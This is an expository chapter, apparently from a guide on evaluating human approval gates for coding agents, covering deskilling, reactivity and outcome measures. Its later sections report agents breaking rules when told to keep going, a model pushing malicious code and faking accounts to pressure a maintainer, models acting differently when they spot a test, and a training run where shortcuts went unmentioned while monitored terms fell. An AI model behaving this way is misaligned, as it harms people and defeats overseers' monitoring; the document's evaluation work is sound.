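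Operators may also get worse at work they share with a machine. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help detect growths. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

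This is a before-and-after comparison without a control group. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists trends over time, changes in the mix of patients and the season as possible explanations for the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The fall remained after statistical adjustment, but adjustment can only account for recorded differences. Three months also seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, so if AI did cause the fall, they may instead have been paying less attention.

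A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Among the six experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres hardly changed, from 28.3 per cent before AI to 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent afterwards.

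The last figure, too, reflects a change in who did the examinations, which makes it look as though the less experienced doctors kept more than half of their gain. The three doctors with the lowest detection rates at the start did 299 of the group's 678 examinations in the first phase but only 56 of 476 in the last. If every doctor had done the same share as in the first phase, the final rate would have been about 30 per cent, slightly below the starting rate. Pedersen and colleagues' own model, which allows for differences between doctors, also shows practically no change.

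Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations during the second period, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so a loss of attention might fade once the AI is gone. Ordinary practice may also have hidden a loss in Norway, since the less experienced doctors had practised for another 17 months on average by the last phase. This is a reason to log, for each decision at an approval gate, whether the reviewer had automated help and how recently they had worked without it.

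### How quickly people adapt

Some adaptation happens within a single session. *ZORO* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that makes a coding agent prove it has followed the user's written rules before it moves to the next step. Twelve experienced users each completed two tasks in a session of at most two hours. The agent passed 60 of 77 rule checks (77.9 per cent) in the first task and 84 of 89 (94.4 per cent) in the second.

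The users rewrote rules between the tasks. They reused 56 rules, of which the agent had applied 13 incorrectly the first time. The users reworded those 13, and the agent then applied 12 of them correctly. Since the tool invites users to reword rules, the rewording is a mediator and belongs to the tool's total effect. But there was no control group, the second task differed from the first, and some rules that failed once would have passed the next time without rewording. A reworded rule may also be easier to satisfy. A team that logs only the pass rate can't distinguish this from an improvement in how well the agent follows rules, so it should keep a dated copy of every version of each rule.

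Koczy, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Body, Two Minds*, measured similarly quick learning with a wearable robotic hand that grasps objects by itself. Forty-four people did a set of five two-handed tasks, including drilling a hole and scooping ice cream, three times. Their average time fell from 306 seconds to 251 and then 235, a drop of 23.3 per cent, and more than three-quarters of the improvement came by the second attempt. Participants used a different version of the grasping software each time. They took 12.5 per cent longer with the slowest version than with the fastest, a difference that could be due to chance, so practice mattered more than the software.

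The researchers could separate the effect of each version from the effect of practice because they varied the order of the versions across participants. If everybody had used the versions in the same order, the last would have looked best because people had practised. When a company replaces one gate with another, all its operators use the two in the same order, so practice could make the new gate look better than it is. *Smooth Operator*, a study of people remotely controlling a robotic hand, notes that operators tire as well as learn, so successive attempts by one person are not independent.

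The design in *Smooth Operator* (2026) combines a balanced order with a statistical model that gives each operator a separate baseline. The percentages for drilling won't carry over to code review because the tasks are too different. But operators are probably also still practicing during their first days with a new gate, so the log should include the date each operator first used it.

### Changes in the agents

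Model updates are the most obvious change, but logs often omit them. Three major models came out during the period that He and colleagues studied, but the company's records did not include which model each developer was using. Everyone could switch in the same month, and after the last release only 36 developers were still working without AI. He and colleagues could therefore conclude only that AI had raised output 1.5-fold to 2.09-fold, depending on how much of the increase shared by all developers was due to AI. They doubt that better logs would have settled the question, because people adopted each model gradually while also using AI more. A company that controls its own updates could estimate their effect better by giving them to different teams at different times.

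An agent can also change while its model stays the same. Many agents keep a memory of notes from earlier tasks, which they reread in later ones. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviews systems that learn a user's preferences from the user's edits across sessions. Suppose an agent notes that reviewers refuse direct changes to the production database, and stops proposing them. Refusals and incidents both fall because of the gate. If an engineer had instead added the same instruction after reading about an accident elsewhere, both would fall for a reason unrelated to the gate. A dated copy of the agent's instructions and memory at the start of each task would show which happened.

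Agents may also respond to how closely their users engage. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on three tasks that they could not complete without breaking a documented rule. In one, the agent had to deploy software that needed an approval nobody had given. The right response was to stop and report the problem. The researchers added a prompt telling the agent to keep going until it finished, and varied what a scripted user wrote at each checkpoint.

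| Scripted user | Runs in which the agent broke a rule |
|---|---|
| Questioning: asks why the agent is confident in its last action | 41.7% |
| Silent | 47.2% |
| Assenting: tells the agent to continue | 48.6% |
| Delegating: says it trusts the agent to handle the task | 65.3% |

These figures pool three models with publicly available weights, with 144 runs for each type of user. Lee and colleagues group the last three users together as "quiet" and conclude that questioning makes agents safer, but the evidence comes mostly from the delegating user. Rates for the silent and assenting users differed from the rate for the questioning user by only five to seven points, a gap that could easily be due to chance with this many runs. A commercial model broke rules much less often, in 2.1 per cent of runs with the questioning user and 6.2 per cent with the delegating one. The users were scripts and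 the tasks were impossible by design, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary work.

Even so, the experiment shows how an evaluation could blame the wrong cause. If operators feel protected by a new gate and start telling agents that they trust them, the agents may break more rules, and the team may blame the model. Logging whether operators ask questions or approve work without asking any would at least help the team see that the operators' behavior might be the cause.

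The wording of the prompt affected rule-breaking more than the presence of a user did. With no user present, the prompt to keep going raised rule-breaking from 38.9 to 68.8 per cent. The software that ran the agents also added its own instruction to keep working but did not save it in the transcripts, so Lee and colleagues had to recover the text from a copy of the software. Teams should log the full prompt that reaches the model, including the parts they did not write.

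### Changes in the workload

Delegating more work to agents creates more work to review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an automated reviewer checked rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share of all pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, and the typical reviewer approved about twice as many without comment.

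The share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise. That is mildly reassuring, but this measure misses many defects and incidents. If the company had introduced a human approval gate in June 2025 and evaluated it in April 2026, reviewers would have had twice the load during the evaluation that they had when the gate began.

Other companies seem to have had the same experience. In the survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8 per cent of 239 reviewers reported having more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. The reviewers were answering from memory, whereas a log would show when the increase began.

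The timing matters because a heavier workload can lead a team to add oversight as well as result from it. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that teams adopt AI reviewers because pull requests are increasing, rather than AI reviewers making the volume harder to manage. A surge of work may also cause the incidents that lead a team to add a gate, which makes the surge a confounder. Monthly volumes from before the gate are the best way to tell this surge from extra delegation encouraged by the gate, although both can happen in the same team.

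It is safer for the operator to choose a task's category when assigning it than to infer the category later from its title. He et al. estimate that bug fixes grew faster than pull requests as a whole, but they classified the work partly by title. AI tools write more uniform titles than people do, so part of the apparent shift in the mix could be a change in labelling. The log should also cover work that engineers keep for themselves. Otherwise, a team that takes its riskiest jobs away from agents will appear to have had fewer risky jobs.

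### How rarely studies follow both sides

One of these changes can lead to another. A heavier load may lead reviewers to approve more without comment, agents may then break more rules, and operators may respond by rewriting the agents' instructions. He and colleagues measured the first step in a real company, and Lee and colleagues tested something like the second with scripted users, but neither study followed the whole sequence.

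Few studies are set up to record how operators, agents and workloads change. Of the 50 works on human–AI collaboration that Moghaddam and Alipour reviewed in September 2026, only seven examined people and AI adapting to each other. Twelve looked only at people adapting to AI, eight looked only at AI adapting to people, and 23 used one-off designs in which neither adapted. The reviewers chose works to cover a range of mechanisms, so seven in 50 is not an estimate for the whole field. Only 11 of the 50 observed more than one episode, and one episode is too short to show operators and agents adjusting to each other over months.

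## Separating the effect of oversight from the effect of being observed

Recording how people work can change how they work. Suppose the team of twelve engineers invites a researcher to study its approval gate, and the researcher arrives in the week the gate goes live. The engineers may review proposals more carefully because somebody is taking notes, and incidents may fall for that reason. *Reactivity* is a change in behaviour caused by awareness of being observed or studied. In people it is often called the Hawthorne effect, after a factory near Chicago where many textbooks say researchers discovered it in the 1920s. The factory's records give little support for that account, but studies elsewhere have measured reactivity, and some found a large effect.

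### The Hawthorne studies

Between November 1924 and April 1927, the Western Electric Company and the National Research Council tested whether better lighting made workers more productive at the company's Hawthorne Works, a telephone equipment factory. The workers were women who assembled relays (switches for telephone exchanges) or wound coils of wire. In the first winter the experimenters varied the artificial light in three rooms, and after that in only one. The levels ranged from 4 to 36 foot-candles. In the last phase they blacked out the windows and dimmed the lamps in steps, down to 1.4 foot-candles for a single day. They told the workers about each change.

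In 1927 researchers began a second study, in which six women made relays in a separate room. The researchers changed the women's rest breaks, meals and hours. Output usually rose after a change, even one that only restored an earlier arrangement. But the women also earned more than before and discussed their output with a supervisor, so they had other reasons to work faster.

Later accounts made the results simpler and more surprising. In the usual version, productivity rose every time the lighting changed, and kept rising when the experimenters went back to the original poor light. Some management writers concluded that attention to employees matters more than their working conditions.

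Nobody had analysed the lighting data properly, and experts thought the records no longer existed. Levitt and List (2009), in *Was there Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, found them in archives in Milwaukee and Boston. Output did rise sharply on the days when the lighting changed. All of those days were Mondays, because staff altered the lamps on Sundays, when the factory was closed. Output rose just as sharply on Mondays when nothing had changed, since it was always very low on Saturdays. (A team that changes its gate on a Monday should likewise compare that Monday with other Mondays.)

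The longer-term pattern is no more convincing as evidence that being studied raised output. Output climbed to about 10 per cent above its starting level during the first winter and fell back after the experiment paused in April, but workers probably just produced less in summer. When the experiment resumed in one room, output also rose in the two rooms no longer taking part, and the following summer it fell in all three. In the experimental room, output reached its highest level near the end of the records, when no experiment was running.

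Levitt and List found hints of a smaller effect. After they adjusted for trends, weather and the amount of light, output was 3 to 4 per cent higher while experiments were running than before they began. The difference disappeared when they compared only days in the same room and month, so output did not jump when an experiment started or stopped. A slow response to being studied could produce this pattern, but so could anything else that gradually raised output in that room. Workers also responded slightly more to lamps, which the experimenters controlled, than to daylight, although a typical change in lamplight raised output by less than 1 per cent. Levitt and List also recovered daily records from the relay study and again found little support for the effect.

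### Several effects under one name

*Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) examined 19 studies that set out to detect or measure the effect, all but one in the health sciences. Twelve found at least some statistically significant evidence of it, five clearly found none, and two were probably too small to tell. Across the 14 studies with yes-or-no outcomes, the pooled odds ratio was 1.17 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.06 to 1.30). If half of a group would normally do something, an odds ratio of 1.17 means that about 54 per cent do it when researchers study them. The five randomised trials among the 14 had a pooled odds ratio of only 1.06, with a confidence interval that included no effect.

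These averages are not much use because the studies covered such different things. Ten paediatricians normally prescribed unnecessary antibiotics in 46 per cent of viral cases, but in 17 per cent when researchers recorded their consultations. (According to the review, this comparison is prone to bias.) Knowing they were in a study, however, did not lead academic peer reviewers to write better reviews, or obstetricians to estimate babies' weights more accurately. These results may mean that observation helps most when people already know what to do but haven't been doing it. An engineer watched by a researcher may open every file in a proposed change and still be no better at spotting a subtle fault.

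McCambridge and colleagues conclude that there is "no single Hawthorne effect" and that researchers should stop using the term without qualification. They suspect it is most often used to explain away unexpected results. Later that year, McCambridge, Kypri and Elbourne (2014) proposed replacing the term with "research participation effects", a phrase from the title of their paper. Naming the particular mechanism is more useful to an evaluator, because different mechanisms bias the result in different directions.

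People may work harder because they want to look good to whoever is watching, or change their behavior because a question made them think. In one trial that McCambridge and colleagues review, 11 of the 123 men who filled in a questionnaire about a prostate cancer test went on to have the test, compared with 2 of the 126 who did not.

*Demand characteristics* are cues in a study that let participants guess what the researchers expect or hope to find. If a researcher introduces the gate as a promising safety measure, engineers may try to help by refusing a few extra proposals, or hesitate to report an incident that got past the gate. The paediatricians believed their study was about communication, so demand characteristics are unlikely to explain their restraint.

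The *John Henry effect* occurs when people in a control group work harder because they know they are being compared with a group that has something new. If one team gets a gate and another does not, engineers in the second team may check their agents' work unusually carefully to prove that they don't need one. The gate would then look less useful than it is. A wish to please the researcher would usually make it look more useful, so an evaluator can't correct for reactivity by subtracting a fixed amount from the result.

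### Measurements in hospitals

Some of the clearest measurements of the effect of being observed come from hand hygiene, because a hospital can automatically count how often staff use hand rub, whether or not an observer is present. Hagel, Reischke and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying the Hawthorne Effect in Hand Hygiene Compliance*, did this in one German intensive care unit. An observer stayed in a four-bed room for two hours at a time, while electronic dispensers counted every use throughout the eight-hour shift. Across 48 of these audits, staff used hand rub 21 times an hour with the observer present and 8 times an hour during the rest of the shift.

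Staff knew that the dispensers were recording them, and the hospital had installed the devices at least eight months before the study. The study therefore estimates the effect of adding a visible observer to a permanent log, but not the effect of the log itself. Its estimate may also be too high because, although the observer picked times at random on the day, Hagel and colleagues could not control for how busy the staff were during the audits.

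Another German study dealt with part of this problem by comparing the same rooms at the same hours on different days. Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026), in *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, counted 3.9 uses per patient per hour on mornings with an observer and 2.6 on mornings without one. That is 1.5 times as many with an observer, compared with almost three times in the study by Hagel and colleagues. The hospitals may differ, but busier hours could explain some of the gap. The observer saw staff clean their hands on 70 per cent of the occasions when they should have. Rahe and colleagues estimated that the figure was normally 53 per cent, because use was "24%" lower without an observer. But 2.6 is a third lower than 3.9, which would make the normal figure about 47 per cent.

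The effect of being observed varies too much for an evaluator to borrow a correction from another study. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* reports gaps between open and covert observation of 7 to 16 percentage points in work before 2009 and 30 to 34 points in later work. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* reports that in a São Paulo intensive care unit, human observers recorded compliance of 56.3 per cent in one phase and 64.7 per cent in another, while an electronic system recorded 40.3 per cent when no observer was present. Hagel and colleagues cite a study in which observation raised compliance from 79 to 98 per cent in units that were already good at hand hygiene, but only from 40 to 47 per cent in other units.

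People's behaviour also seems to depend on who or what is watching. At the hospital that Rahe and colleagues studied, a well-known hygiene specialist had for years recorded compliance of 80 to 85 per cent, while their student observer recorded 70 per cent. *Who Is in the Room?* (De Masi, Manzano and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which video cameras changed behaviour less often than human observers did. An engineer may therefore react more to a visiting researcher than to a monitor that logs every approval.

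In *The Hawthorne Effect*, McCarney, Warner and colleagues (2007) randomised how much attention participants received during a trial of ginkgo, a herbal extract, in 176 people with dementia. Half had full assessments at home at the start and after two, four and six months. The other half had a shorter assessment at the start and a full one at six months. At six months, the group assessed more often scored 2 points better on a 70-point test of memory and thinking (95 per cent confidence interval 0.1 to 3.9). McCarney and colleagues note that trials of a common class of dementia drugs report benefits of about this size.

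The trial is weaker evidence than its design suggests. The result covers only the 140 people with usable scores, and everyone involved knew who was getting more visits. People who had taken the test several times may also have improved with practice. McCarney and colleagues changed the word lists each time to limit this, but they can't rule it out.

The people with more visits also rated their own quality of life 1.4 points lower, on a scale from 13 to 52. McCarney and colleagues suggest that these participants may have known the researchers better and been more honest about their difficulties. Engineers might similarly report more incidents to a researcher they have come to trust, which would make a gate look worse.

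### Attention that stays and attention that leaves

The effect of being watched is sometimes part of the effect of oversight. Suppose a company plans to monitor its agents permanently, and engineers take more care because they know that a reviewer will see the results. Their extra care is a mediator, so it belongs in the estimate of the total effect, and it may be most of what the monitor achieves. A researcher's attention ends with the study, and the company then loses any benefit it brought. The evaluator therefore needs to separate attention that will continue from attention that exists only because of the study.

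Suppose that the number of incidents in eight weeks depends on the gate and the researcher as follows:

| | No researcher | Researcher present |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 20 | 14 |
| Gate | 12 | 10 |

If the researcher arrives with the gate, the team sees incidents fall from 20 to 10. Once the researcher leaves, there will be 12. The apparent effect is therefore the sum of the gate's lasting effect and the researcher's:

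$$-10 = (-8) + (-2)$$

Now suppose the researcher is present both before and after the gate goes live. Incidents fall from 14 to 10, so the gate appears to prevent only 4, half as many as it will prevent in normal use. The researcher's presence had already prevented some of the incidents that the gate would have stopped. *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care* (Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues, 2022) describes a real trial of posters and pamphlets about flu vaccination in doctors' waiting rooms. Vaccination rose in both groups while public health data indicated a decrease, so attention may have raised vaccination in both.

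A long baseline reduces the problem because people's reactions to a constant observer can fade. In one study in the review by McCambridge and colleagues, the quality of care that patients reported rose by 13 per cent when researchers sat in on consultations, then returned to its earlier level within 10 to 15 consultations. If the researcher joins the team two months before the gate goes live, much of the reaction should have faded by then. Occasional visits may not have the same benefit. Hagel and colleagues studied a hospital that had audited hand hygiene regularly since 2012, and its staff still reacted strongly to an observer in the winter of 2013–14.

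Engineers are already used to routine logs, so using them adds no new attention. The company should still tell engineers that it analyses these records. Hagel and colleagues report ethical objections to covert observation without consent, and doubt that it can stay secret for long. If managers start using the logs to judge individuals, engineers will probably react to them too. Checking whether the approvals were right requires other measures, such as seeded cases (test items with known right answers placed among real work).

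Equal attention means giving both conditions the same interviews, questionnaires and meetings. If engineers with the gate have a weekly call with the researcher, engineers without it should too. This stops the evaluator from crediting the gate with the effect of the calls, but the calls may still hide part of the gate's benefit, as in the fall from 14 to 10. Equal attention doesn't prevent the John Henry effect either. Promising the control team a gate later might reduce the rivalry, although engineers who expect a gate may start changing their habits early.

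The most direct check is to keep the gate and continue logging after the researcher leaves. In the example, incidents would rise from 10 to 12. Reviewer fatigue could also cause a rise, but the timing should help to distinguish it from the effect of being observed. Rahe and colleagues found that hand-rub use returned to its usual level immediately after the observer left, and *Out of sight, out of mind* (Vaisman, Bannerman and Matelski, 2020) also found that the effect of observers on hand hygiene lasted only a limited time. A jump in incidents in the week the researcher leaves suggests an effect of being observed, whereas a slow rise over months looks more like fatigue. This check is harder to apply when the researcher works for the company. At Manji's startup, the researcher was also the technical lead, so the observer may have remained after the study ended.

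### Whether agents respond to observation

Agents act on the text in their prompts, so a statement that somebody is monitoring them could change what they do. A gate may permanently add such a statement, for example that a person will review the agent's action. Any resulting change in behavior is part of the gate's total effect, unlike a change caused by a notice that a researcher adds for the study.

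*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested whether a monitoring notice made models more open about what had influenced them. Eleven models answered multiple-choice questions containing a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a statement that a user who is usually correct believes the answer is B. The models mentioned the hint in their written reasoning in 20.7 per cent of 1,908 trials without the notice and 21.8 per cent of 1,911 trials with it. This difference of 1.1 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

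The average may hide real responses by individual models. For instance, disclosure by Claude Opus 4 rose from 7 to 15 per cent, while disclosure by GPT-5.2 fell from 2.0 to 0.5 per cent. In a separate experiment, Mehta compared a plain notice with one that also promised higher ratings for transparency and warned that hidden influences would be flagged. Disclosure occurred in 33.2 per cent of trials with the plain notice and 39.5 per cent with the stronger one. With 220 trials for each wording, that difference could also be due to chance.

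Even a clear increase would have been hard to interpret, because the notice also asked models to make sure their reasoning was accurate. The measure was also crude, since a program counted a hint as disclosed if it found words such as "notice" or "believes", and nobody checked how often the program was wrong.

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, report that observation changes models' language. They had four copies of GPT-5.2 debate whether AI is conscious, in 100 sessions that differed only in what the prompt said about observers. From the first round to the last, variety of vocabulary (the number of different words divided by the total number of words) rose by 24.9 per cent when the prompt said that university researchers were strictly observing the debate, 20.6 per cent when it said that nobody was, and 17.7 per cent when it described researchers as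 an audience who were not monitoring.

After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between strict observation and the passive audience was statistically significant. The difference between strict observation and no observation was not, so the study provides weaker evidence of reactivity than its title implies. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo also report that the averages from two runs were within half a percentage point of each other in every condition. With 20 debates per condition and this much variation between debates, separate runs should typically differ by a point or two, so the close match is odd and not especially reassuring.

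The two studies are compatible, because a model can vary its vocabulary without disclosing any more about its reasoning. GPT-5.2, which was tested in both, may have done this. Neither study gave agents work with real consequences, so neither shows whether a notice would change the number of incidents.

Agents may also behave differently when a task looks like a test. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, discovered that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had acted against real people during a test of its hacking abilities. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went outside the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code.

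UK AISI then investigated how Mythos 5 and other models behaved in simulated versions of the test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less and more often said that they were being tested. Training may have made the newer models less likely to attack in any setting, or they may attack less only when they recognise a test, in which case they could behave worse in a real deployment. The results fit either explanation because model version, attack rate and rate of test recognition all changed together. UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about which is right, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

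Models do not always behave better when their reasoning treats a situation as a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Its written belief that the targets were simulated may therefore not have caused the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

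How often models mention tests is also an imperfect measure of how often they recognise them, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In separate work by UK AISI, on tests where models continued sabotage that they had already begun, Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning diverged from its account of its work in 65 per cent of cases, compared with 5 to 8 per cent for two other Claude models.

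A better experiment would keep the model version fixed and vary only how much the task looks like a test. Evaluators can also make tests harder to recognise. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, simulated a coding assistant's work inside an AI laboratory so closely that the tested models could not reliably distinguish the simulation from real deployment.

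Agents should be less likely to recognize a test in a live deployment, where the tasks are real, but a study can bring the problem back if an agent comes across a planted item that looks artificial or a file called "gate trial". The team should keep any mention of the study out of the agents' prompts, files and stored memory. It can also measure the effect of a notice by running the same task with and without it, because an agent with no stored memory starts each run afresh, whereas an engineer would remember the first attempt. However, these repeat runs have to take place in an isolated copy of the product, which may itself look like a test.

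## Choosing outcome measures that survive adaptation

An approval gate can change what a measure means even if nobody reacts to being studied. Suppose the team of twelve engineers sees its approval rate rise from 92 to 96 per cent over six months. Either agents have become safer or reviewers less careful, so the team needs a second measure that would differ between the two cases.

### Counts that change meaning

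An escalation is a request that an agent passes to a person for a decision. Suppose agents escalate 50 destructive database commands a week in the gate's first month and 20 in its sixth, and engineers approve nearly all of them. Agents may need fewer such commands, or engineers may have started running them by hand or through an old script that the gate doesn't cover. The database's log can settle this, because it records every command regardless of who issued it. About 20 destructive commands a week in the sixth month's log would mean that fewer are being run, while about 50 would mean that some 30 a week are bypassing the gate. Any study that counts escalations, as Ghadamian's does, needs a check like this.

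Approval rates are harder to interpret because they depend on two unknown quantities. If $h$ is the share of proposals that are harmful and $c$ is the share of harmful proposals that reviewers catch, the refusal rate is $h \times c$ (assuming that reviewers never refuse a harmless proposal). With 200 proposals a month, the rise from 92 to 96 per cent could come about in either of these ways:

| | Before | Agents improve | Reviewers stop reading |
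|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful proposals | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Share caught | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Refusals | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Approval rate | 92% | 96% | 96% |
| Harmful proposals approved | 4 | 2 | 12 |

The companion measure here is an estimate of $c$, which the team can get from seeded cases. Approvals can also rise because agents get better at producing work that looks correct. Mitchell and colleagues note that experienced developers tend to assume code is correct if it passes its tests.

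The number of reported incidents depends on who looks for them and where. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) recounts how Anthropic reviewed 141,006 sessions of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which its models had reached real systems outside the tests. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in sessions that the review had left out, so the count rose without any new incident having occurred.

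Introducing an approval gate can raise the number of recorded incidents if the team starts searching harder, or lower it if engineers are reluctant to report mistakes they approved. To separate a change in incidents from a change in searching or reporting, the team can examine the same number of randomly chosen sessions in the same way each month, whether or not anyone has complained. It should also publish the share of sessions for which it has complete logs.

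### Feeling careful and catching errors

Asking reviewers how carefully they work does not solve the problem, because they may not notice when they stop checking. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI for *Looks Fine to Me*. Some said they approved an agent's commands and checked only whether the final result worked. Several did not realise they had stopped checking until something went wrong.

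The researchers then ran a controlled study in which 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In another two it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in the last two it had a "silent" defect that the checks missed. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that passing the checks did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

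Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish *perceived* oversight (how careful and confident people say they were), *behavioural* oversight (what they visibly did to check the work) and *effective* oversight (whether they found and fixed the planted defect). These measures gave different results in the silent-defect tasks. Participants did some checking beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of 71 cases, but fixed the defect in only 28. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

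Much of the checking could not have revealed the defect. In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In 23 of the 71 cases, participants did only general checks, such as asking the agent to review its own code. In another five, they produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it.

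After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 27.8 per cent in the first round to 51.4 per cent in the second, while the share of cases with extra checking stayed at about 92 per cent. A team that measured only whether reviewers did any extra checking would have missed the improvement.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task when they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. These times include any repair, so finding the defect may have caused some of the difference. Logged review times at a gate have a similar problem if the clock keeps running while the reviewer writes up a fault.

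The 39 per cent success rate will not carry over to professional code review. The participants were mostly intermediate programmers doing exercises, and one said the tasks felt too low-stakes to justify much effort. The gap between confidence and success is more likely to carry over, since an engineer who misses a fault usually has no reason to feel unsure.

### Agents that stop mentioning shortcuts

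Measures of agents' behaviour can change meaning as well. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can search this text for signs of a shortcut, such as making a test pass without fixing the fault. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning too.

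Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms related to shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features typical of shortcuts became 26 per cent more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took but did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

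If shortcuts increased by 26 per cent, as the solutions suggest, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have recorded a large improvement even though the behaviour got worse.

This was a small run that did not contribute to any production model. But in a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall. The twelve engineers don't train models, but they could create similar pressure by rewriting an agent's instructions until their monitor stops raising alarms. Measuring what the agent did would be more reliable, such as whether it deleted a test or changed it so that it no longer checked anything.

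### Seeded cases

Airports have long had to measure how well screeners catch items they almost never see. Many use threat image projection, in which software inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs into the images of passengers' bags. When screeners suspect a prohibited item, they press a button, and the software immediately shows whether the item was artificial. If it was, they examine the image of the bag again without it.

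*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,199,838 of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners' scores predicted how they did in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. This is good evidence that artificial threats can measure real detection, even though screeners in an earlier study thought about a third of such images looked unrealistic.

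To do the same at an approval gate, the team builds a bank of harmful proposals from past incidents and near misses. Someone who doesn't review at the gate confirms that each one is wrong and that a reviewer could tell from the information on the screen. Software then places these cases in the ordinary queue at random times. If a reviewer approves one, the software must stop it before it reaches the live product. The team counts a case as caught only if the reviewer identifies the fault, since a refusal over a badly named variable would not show that the reviewer had noticed a missing backup. The team should also plant some harmless proposals to measure how often reviewers refuse good work.

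Suppose the team plants 40 harmful cases over eight weeks, and reviewers catch 26. The estimated catch rate is $\hat p$ = 26/40 = 65 per cent. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for a proportion, the Wilson interval, is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $n$ = 40 and $z$ = 1.96. This gives 0.637 ± 0.142, or about 50 to 78 per cent.

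The team can also use the catch rate to estimate how many real errors got through. If reviewers refused 13 harmful proposals in the same eight weeks, agents probably made about 13/0.65 = 20, and reviewers missed about 7. The ends of the interval for the catch rate give about 4 and 13 missed. The true uncertainty is larger, because the count of 13 is also subject to chance. This estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones.

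Forty cases are too few to detect most changes. If reviewers caught only 18 of 40 in the next eight weeks, their catch rate would have fallen by 20 percentage points, but the 95 per cent interval for the fall would run from −1 to 41 points. With 160 cases in each period and the same rates, it would run from 9 to 31 points. Even these intervals are too narrow if a few reviewers handle most of the cases, because results from the same reviewer tend to be similar.

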